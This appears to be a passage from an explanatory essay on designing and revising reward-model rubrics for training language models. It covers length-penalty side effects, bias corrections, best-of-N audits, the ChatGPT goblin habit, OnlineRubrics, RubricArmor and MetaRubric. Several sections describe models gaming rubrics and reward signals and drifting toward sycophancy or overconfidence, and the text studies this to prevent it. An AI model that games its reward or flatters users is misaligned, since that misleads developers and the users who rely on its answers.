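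The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, not that they are common, and audit scores are still somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models worked for choosing among finished responses and 0.61 with how well they worked for reinforcement learning.

### What responses from trained models add

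A matching theorem shows that the outcomes can be told apart using responses from both trained policies. The developer measures the average value of each policy's responses and the average of every spurious feature, then looks up the result in the table of outcomes. The proof is short because those averages define the outcomes. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The reward, the true value and the features all stay within fixed limits on the starting model's responses.
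- No feature is a copy or a weighted sum of the others on the audited responses.
- Each feature can change while the others stay the same.
- Someone can measure the true value of the new responses.
- Someone has listed the spurious features.

Text doesn't always meet the third assumption. A very short answer can't contain twenty exclamation marks, for instance, so a count of them is never fully separate from length. The method also compares only averages. If a model became too confident on half of its answers and too hesitant on the other half, its average confidence might not change. And with a finite sample, the developer has to decide how large a difference must be to count.

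### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was the score from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four models with different random seeds at each penalty, for 600 steps each.

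| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correct answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

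The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but on open trivia questions the model was wrong more often and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems. Neither problem appeared in training without the penalty, so the penalty seems to be the cause. The changes at the lower penalty could be due to chance. Even at the higher penalty, the uncertainty range for accuracy on open questions is wide, from 29% to 52%.

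Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy traded length for confidence. They cite evidence that language models write more when unsure, because they add caveats, and that reward models score the same answer higher when it states higher confidence. A length penalty would remove the caveats but leave the reward for sounding sure.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Even if confidence had stayed the same, the loss of accuracy would have counted as overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the trained policy earned more reward by sounding confident, and they didn't measure refusals. They also used only one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts.

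When a schema fails in training, the damage matters more than what the failure is called. A length penalty has the same effect as adding brevity to the list of attributes, so adding one attribute can make an unlisted one worse.

It is hard to predict which attribute training will make worse. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, but in the training experiment the model became no more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. An earlier experiment with the same kind of penalty ended in overly cautious refusals instead, though nobody measured whether the penalty had made them more common.

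### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias, using five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Huang and colleagues' 2025 method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. On a set of general requests, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037.

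But when a reward model picks the best answer, it compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length rose slightly after the correction, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23, so the corrected reward favoured short answers more strongly than the original had favoured long ones. The chosen answers got slightly worse with two of the reward models and slightly better with two others. On maths problems, the share of correct answers among those chosen by one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

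The other method, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It improved the chosen answers with four reward models and worsened them with the fifth. Several of the same researchers had developed it.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or training methods. None reports enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation.

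| Evidence about the responses after training or selection | Works |
|---|---|
| They got worse in at least one setting | 5 |
| They got better, but nobody tracked enough other features | 12 |
| No measurement isolates the effect of the correction on their value | 13 |

Two of the five entries in the first row, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Fein and colleagues, are there because of the new tests. The third row includes HelpSteer and ArmoRM. The published evidence can't rule out that 25 of the corrections failed, but it doesn't show that they did. No work in the survey measured the confidence of a trained policy's responses, although confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to affect.

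Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, come closer to the recommended test. Their method edits the final layer of a reward model to reduce its reliance on whichever of several predefined attributes most affect its scores. They then trained two small models with GRPO and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B, with quality on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Training reward | Quality | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
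|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |

Training on the edited reward produced better answers without most of the extra length. Confidence is one of the attributes Liu and colleagues can edit, but the judge didn't rate it after training, so the side effect seen in the length-penalty experiment could have occurred here without being noticed.

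### Attributes that nobody has named

A developer can track only features that someone has named. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and recommend that developers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". Their positive result can't guarantee that a schema has no harmful omissions, because the worst omission may be a feature nobody has named.

Even without a complete list of attributes, the developer can still use holistic judgments to measure whether responses became more or less valuable overall. This is also the more useful measurement for finding omissions, because an attribute that people care about is not spurious, so in this framework a change in it matters only through its effect on value.

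This fails when the judges can't see the problem. A patient who reads an invented survival statistic has no reason to doubt it, and may like the answer better because it is specific. It can also fail when a larger gain outweighs a loss. If the new answers are much clearer but slightly more alarming, patients may prefer them overall, and the developer won't learn that the answers could have been clear without being alarming.

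### Choosing the best of more and more responses

Best-of-$N$ sampling can reveal problems before training and takes little compute. The starting model writes $N$ responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest schema score. Raising $N$ selects more strongly for a high score without changing the model. People then judge the chosen responses without seeing the schema.

Suppose the starting model writes the answer with invented statistics once in 100 attempts rather than once in 10,000, and that its other answers again have $x=1$ and $z=0$.

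| $N$ | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.85 | −0.85 |

The score and the value move in opposite directions, which is a clear warning. The developer can then read the winners at $N=256$ to see what they have in common. Liu and colleagues used these last three values of $N$ to check whether their edited reward still selected needlessly long answers.

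The method can find only what the starting model already writes fairly often. If the model wrote the bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at $N=256$ would be under 3% for each prompt, but reinforcement learning could still make it common. Lamparth and colleagues therefore accept a short training run as an alternative. They also recommend testing at least two starting models from different families, because their theorem shows that the same reward can help one model and harm another.

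### Comparing the new model with the old one

After training, the developer can show responses from the starting and trained models side by side, hide which is which, and ask for an overall preference. Mahmoud and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they left out the rubric. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a version for AI agents that work on software. GPT-5 read 30 pairs of attempts at the same tasks, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. It picked the trained agent as the winner in 25 pairs. For each pair, it also rated its confidence and tagged the behaviour it saw.

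Thirty pairs are enough to show that the trained agent was probably better overall, but not to find a rare fault. If 1% of a model's responses contain an invented statistic, a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including one. A sample of about 300 raises that chance to 95%. The developer should also repeat the comparison during training, because a policy that looks better after 200 steps may look worse after 600.

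### Asking what changed

Developers can also ask an open question about how the two models differ, instead of measuring features from a list. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to list the most prominent traits in a model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, then measured which version showed each trait more across 1,024 prompts. The model tended to plan an answer from start to finish before the training, and went back to revise earlier parts of its plan after it. The measurement matters because a language model asked for differences will usually find some.

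The wording of a question can reintroduce the limits of a fixed list. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language model compares responses from before and after fine-tuning and writes a report of 200 to 300 words on what changed. The model is asked only about behaviour related to safety and told to treat most isolated examples as exceptions. These instructions are sensible for a safety audit, but the report would probably not mention that medical answers had become colder.

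A more active approach is to question both models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses an AI agent that forms hypotheses about what fine-tuning changed, then asks questions it expects the two models to answer differently. This can reveal changes that ordinary prompts rarely bring out, but the agent still has to think of the right hypothesis.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures, which nobody would have put on a list of attributes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everything else. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried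 to make it nerdy* reports that the company and some users noticed a further rise after the release of GPT-5.4, and that OpenAI's investigation then found the first link to the cause.

Gizmodo reports that OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained these words with outputs that didn't. One reward signal scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than otherwise similar answers that didn't. The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, because later training can reinforce a style that an earlier reward encouraged.

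Comparing word counts before and after training might have caught this early, even if no one had thought to look for goblins. This comparison would not catch a loss of calmness, which has no particular vocabulary. To detect that, a developer could apply Movva and colleagues' autoencoder to pairs of responses from the old and new models, so that the features it finds describe what training changed.

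Someone still has to decide which changes matter. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It counted raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

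## How should a list be revised when something is missing?

If training has made medical answers more alarming, a developer might add "calm" to the schema. The developer then also has to give the new attribute a weight and a definition that a verifier can apply, and may have to change the old weights. The developer also has to check that the model can't earn the new points with a stock phrase. Sometimes the fault is in an existing attribute, and the developer can fix that one instead of adding another.

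### What should prompt a revision?

Many classification systems include an "other" category, and heavy use of it suggests that the named categories don't fit. DSM-IV, the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 manual of mental disorders, named two main eating disorders, anorexia and bulimia. People whose eating disorder matched neither definition received a diagnosis of "eating disorder not otherwise specified". In many clinics, this became the most common eating disorder diagnosis.

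The next edition, DSM-5 (2013), made binge-eating disorder a separate diagnosis and relaxed the existing definitions. A diagnosis of bulimia now required binges once a week instead of twice, and a woman could be diagnosed with anorexia without missing her periods. Some patients had ended up in the "other" category because a diagnosis was missing, and others because an existing one was too strict.

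A developer can get the same warning by letting raters choose "something else" when no listed attribute explains their preference, and asking them what did. If, for example, they choose it for 6% of pairs before training and 18% afterwards, the model's answers have probably changed in a way the list doesn't describe well. The raters' comments should help show whether the list lacks an attribute or defines one too narrowly. Low use of the option is weaker evidence that the list is fine, because people who have seen a list tend to explain their choices in its terms.

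Criteria also change as people read more responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used a tool for writing criteria and grading a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

Drift is a reason to doubt that people can write a complete list before they see any responses. A developer could still write a first list blind, as *RubricBench* requires, then revise it using one set of responses and test it, without further changes, on another. Graders should also regrade some early responses, because a criterion's meaning may have changed since the first grading.

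### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues automate revision in a method called OnlineRubrics, which their limit on the training error was intended to support. Each training step works like this:

1. For each prompt, the program pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control model. The control is either the model before this training began or the policy from the previous step.
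2. A language model, o3-mini, reads each pair and the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs that a response is gaming the rubric, and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. Its instructions forbid any criterion that isn't based on one of the two responses.
3. A language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and the training algorithm updates the policy.

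Each step of the published algorithm starts again from the original rubric, so a criterion added in one step lasts into the next only if the new responses prompt it again.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, in separate runs, on 1,864 science and maths prompts. People wrote the rubrics, which averaged about 10 criteria per general prompt and 18 per science or maths prompt. The last column of the table comes from the science and maths runs. GPQA is a multiple-choice science test.

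| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus the same general requirements for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
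| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics beat the human rubric on every test. It raised the average score on new general prompts from 61.0 to as much as 63.2, even though that test used only human criteria. But longer answers account for much of the gain on AlpacaEval, where correcting for length shrinks the better version's lead over the human rubric from 8.6 points to 2.4.

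Comparing pairs of responses seems to matter when suggesting criteria, because a single response doesn't show which of its qualities vary between responses. When o3-mini suggested criteria from one response at a time, GPQA accuracy was lower than the original model's.

The rubric writers aimed to make their rubrics "collectively exhaustive", but o3-mini still found many criteria to add. The most common theme among the additions was whether a reader could follow and reproduce the reasoning. Practicality came next (8.3% of the samples), then protection against gaming (7.7%). One criterion against gaming penalises answers that list or specify too much, the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found in models trained on medical rubrics.

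No person chose these additions, though. Since o3-mini decided which differences were improvements, OnlineRubrics would miss any quality that o3-mini overlooks.

### Testing a change before accepting it

OnlineRubrics uses new criteria without first checking that they work. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test every change before training begins. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, such an answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia, an error the rubric doesn't check for. The attack succeeds only if the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious flaw.

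Another model then revises the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the criteria. The reviewer checks that the useful old criteria are still there, that each criterion tests one thing and that none overlap.

Across nine test sets, the revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average, up from 70.1%. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement probably came from better criteria rather than more of them.

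Writing out the bad answer was important. When the attacker only described possible flaws, average accuracy was 71.7%. On a set of difficult chat prompts, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because some repairs penalised good answers for imaginary faults. Training with the full method also produced better models in most comparisons. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.9% before training on rubrics, 30.2% after training on unrevised rubrics and 33.6% after training on revised ones.

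RubricArmor can find only flaws that its attacker identifies and its judge recognises. If neither accounts for how a frightened patient would react, calmness will stay off the list.

An attribute meant to represent what people want should be tested with people. Adding it to the listed attributes should improve predictions of their choices on new pairs, and they should endorse it when they learn about its effect. Different raters should roughly agree on how much of it a response has. A developer can then score responses on the attribute for a while with a weight of zero. DSM-IV similarly described binge-eating disorder in an appendix of conditions that needed more study, almost two decades before DSM-5 made it an official diagnosis.

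The last test is to compare two short training runs, one with the new attribute and one without it.

### Definitions and weights

A criterion can name the right quality and still reward answers that lack it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it the credit.

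To test how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

The MetaRubric method rewrites unclear criteria between stages of training without adding requirements. For example, "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a change only if the change makes the judge agree more with a reference panel's verdicts on a separate set of responses, and another check confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. On HealthBench, MetaRubric changed 45% of 10,448 criteria, and the average length of a criterion grew from 41 words to 46.

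The criterion "The answer is calm" is similarly vague. "The answer says how likely a serious cause is before naming one" is easier to check, but it covers only part of what people mean by calm. The developer may need several criteria like this, with examples of answers that pass and fail.

MetaRubric also adjusts the weights. It groups criteria by importance and by how they depend on the facts in the prompt, then gives more weight to groups that the policy fails more often than average. If $\omega$ is a group's starting weight, $L$ is its failure rate and $\bar L$ is the average failure rate, then

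$$w=\omega\,e^{\tau},\qquad \tau\leftarrow\tau+\eta\,(L-\bar L),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each change. With $\eta=0.5$, a group that fails 60% of the time when the average is 40% gains about 10% in weight. Limits on $\tau$ ensure that an optional extra never outweighs a comparable essential requirement, however often responses miss it.

Adding a new attribute requires a different adjustment, because the old weights may already include part of its value. In the earlier example, a regression on clarity alone gave it a weight of 4.4 instead of 2. Suppose the developer adds calmness with its correct weight of 3 and leaves clarity at 4.4. An answer that is one unit clearer and one unit less calm then scores 1.4 points higher, although its value falls by 1. The developer should therefore refit all the weights together, preferably using some edited responses in which calmness changes and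 clarity doesn't.

Fan and Yoon's results suggest that revising a rubric during training helps. On the accuracy part of the hardest HealthBench prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 with MetaRubric, compared with 10.6 after ordinary training on a fixed rubric. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered MetaRubric's score by 3.2 points.

But when Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy of the model on the final rubric alone, it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. They suggest that the order of the changes mattered, because each change responded to the mistakes the policy was making at the time. They ran each version once, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, a list adapted to one model's mistakes may be a poor guide to what people want in general.

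### Longer lists, overlap and new loopholes

Each added criterion reduces the influence of the existing ones. One expert prompt for OnlineRubrics is a request for an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal. The human rubric has 20 criteria, and one version of OnlineRubrics added 13 more. The human criteria are worth 51 positive points and the additions 43, so the original list accounts for 54% of the available positive points.

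Several additions also repeat human criteria from the original rubric that reward starting from glyoxal, managing hazards, considering other routes and naming chemicals correctly. The merging step doesn't remove this overlap because it compares the new criteria only with one another.

Rubric Dropout, by a different team from RubricArmor's, varies the list without adding to it. At each training step, Yang and colleagues leave out a random subset of the criteria, the same ones for every response to a prompt. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore earns nothing from that criterion at the steps that omit it. They still test the model on the full rubric.

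Leaving out half the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the hardest HealthBench prompts, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. These scores came from the stronger judge, not the training verifier. HealthBench scores peaked at about the same level with or without dropout, so on that benchmark dropout mainly reduced the later decline. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

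Dropout is less effective when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving out similar criteria as a block, which worked better in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout can't make up for a missing attribute. An attribute with no weight in the full list also has none in any random part of it, so if calmness is missing, answers would still get no credit for being calm.

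Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses to a prompt. It scored 27.0% on HealthBench, below ordinary training. MetaRubric's weights helped in its own tests, but they follow a different rule and can change only within limits. The evidence doesn't favour reweighting in general.

Adding a criterion can also create a loophole. If the schema rewards an early statement that most lumps are harmless, the model may start every answer that way, even when a patient's symptoms are urgent. The developer can look for such answers with an attack like RubricArmor's, and can delete the reassuring content to check that the verifier no longer gives credit for it. The developer also needs to monitor unlisted qualities, because the model can start exploiting another feature to score well.

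### Comparing old and new scores

Scores from two versions of a list are not directly comparable. Suppose a list gives 5 points for correctness, 3 for clarity and 2 for brevity. An alarming answer that meets all three criteria scores 100%. If the developer adds 3 points for calmness, the same answer scores 10 out of 13, or 77%.

Suppose last month's model averaged 85% on the old list and this month's model averages 80% on the new one. The developer can check whether the model got worse by scoring last month's saved responses on the new list. If they average 72%, the new model is 8 points better on that list. Scoring the new model on the old list as well shows whether it became calmer but worse in other ways. Both comparisons should use the same verifier, since a stricter one could lower the scores by itself.

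The same applies when a criterion's definition changes but its name stays the same. A rise in anorexia diagnoses after 2013 could partly reflect DSM-5's wider definition rather than an increase in illness.

Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their test rubrics fixed while the training rubrics changed. A fixed test makes the results comparable, but it can't measure improvement in a quality it omits. A developer therefore needs holistic judgments alongside the fixed test.

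### When to stop

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) sets out rules for ending a similar process. The method is for researchers who classify things such as mobile apps. The researcher first decides what the classification is for and excludes any characteristic that doesn't serve that purpose. Each round then starts either from examples or from ideas about what should matter.

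The researcher can stop revising after a round with no additions, merges or splits, if the examples are representative and no dimension repeats another. Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions of this kind and five that require judgment, such as whether the classification is concise and easy to extend. To keep it concise, they suggest about five to nine dimensions.

The rule that a schema should leave out any characteristic that is the same for nearly every example needs an exception. If no existing medical answers contained made-up facts, the rule would remove the criterion against them, and training might then produce answers that contain them. Developers should therefore keep criteria against serious harms even when no current answer fails them. Each round of examples should also include responses from the newest model, because searching the same old answers will soon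 stop revealing anything new.

RubricArmor stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. Its accuracy levels off after the early rounds, much as AutoLibra's coverage did. A developer could measure the explained share on new pairs after each round and stop adding attributes when they no longer raise it by more than the margin of error, except those that protect against something rare and serious.

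Researchers often don't explain how they decided to stop. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found that 77% of 160 studies that built a classification used the method from Nickerson and colleagues, but only 48% clearly reported their ending conditions. It's better to write these conditions down in advance, along with what would restart the search, such as a new model or more frequent use of "something else".

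### General values instead of a longer list

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

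Anthropic had taken a similar approach in January. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that describes the values the company wants its model to have and explains why.

A general value can cover attributes that nobody has listed. For example, OpenAI's version of care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, so it would apply to a patient frightened about a lump even if nobody had thought to list calmness.

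But training still has to turn the value into behaviour, and a person or a model has to judge whether an answer shows care. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and the company is exploring new ways to train them.

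Experiments with general criteria have had mixed results. In the medical experiments described earlier, one broad criterion undid part of the damage from training, while the simplest versions of two others barely helped. When Rezaei and colleagues added the same general requirements to every rubric, scores rose on some tests and fell on others.

Examples can clarify a general value if they cover difficult cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the choice is hard. He considers the new Spec similar to the old one overall. It still contains firm boundaries, default behaviours and rules about whose instructions take priority, so OpenAI hasn't entirely replaced rules with judgment.

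A schema can combine the two approaches by listing the qualities that a verifier can check reliably and adding one general item for everything else. Judges who take points off under the general item should have to give a reason. The item then works like the "other" category in DSM-IV, and a reason that keeps coming up becomes a candidate for the list.
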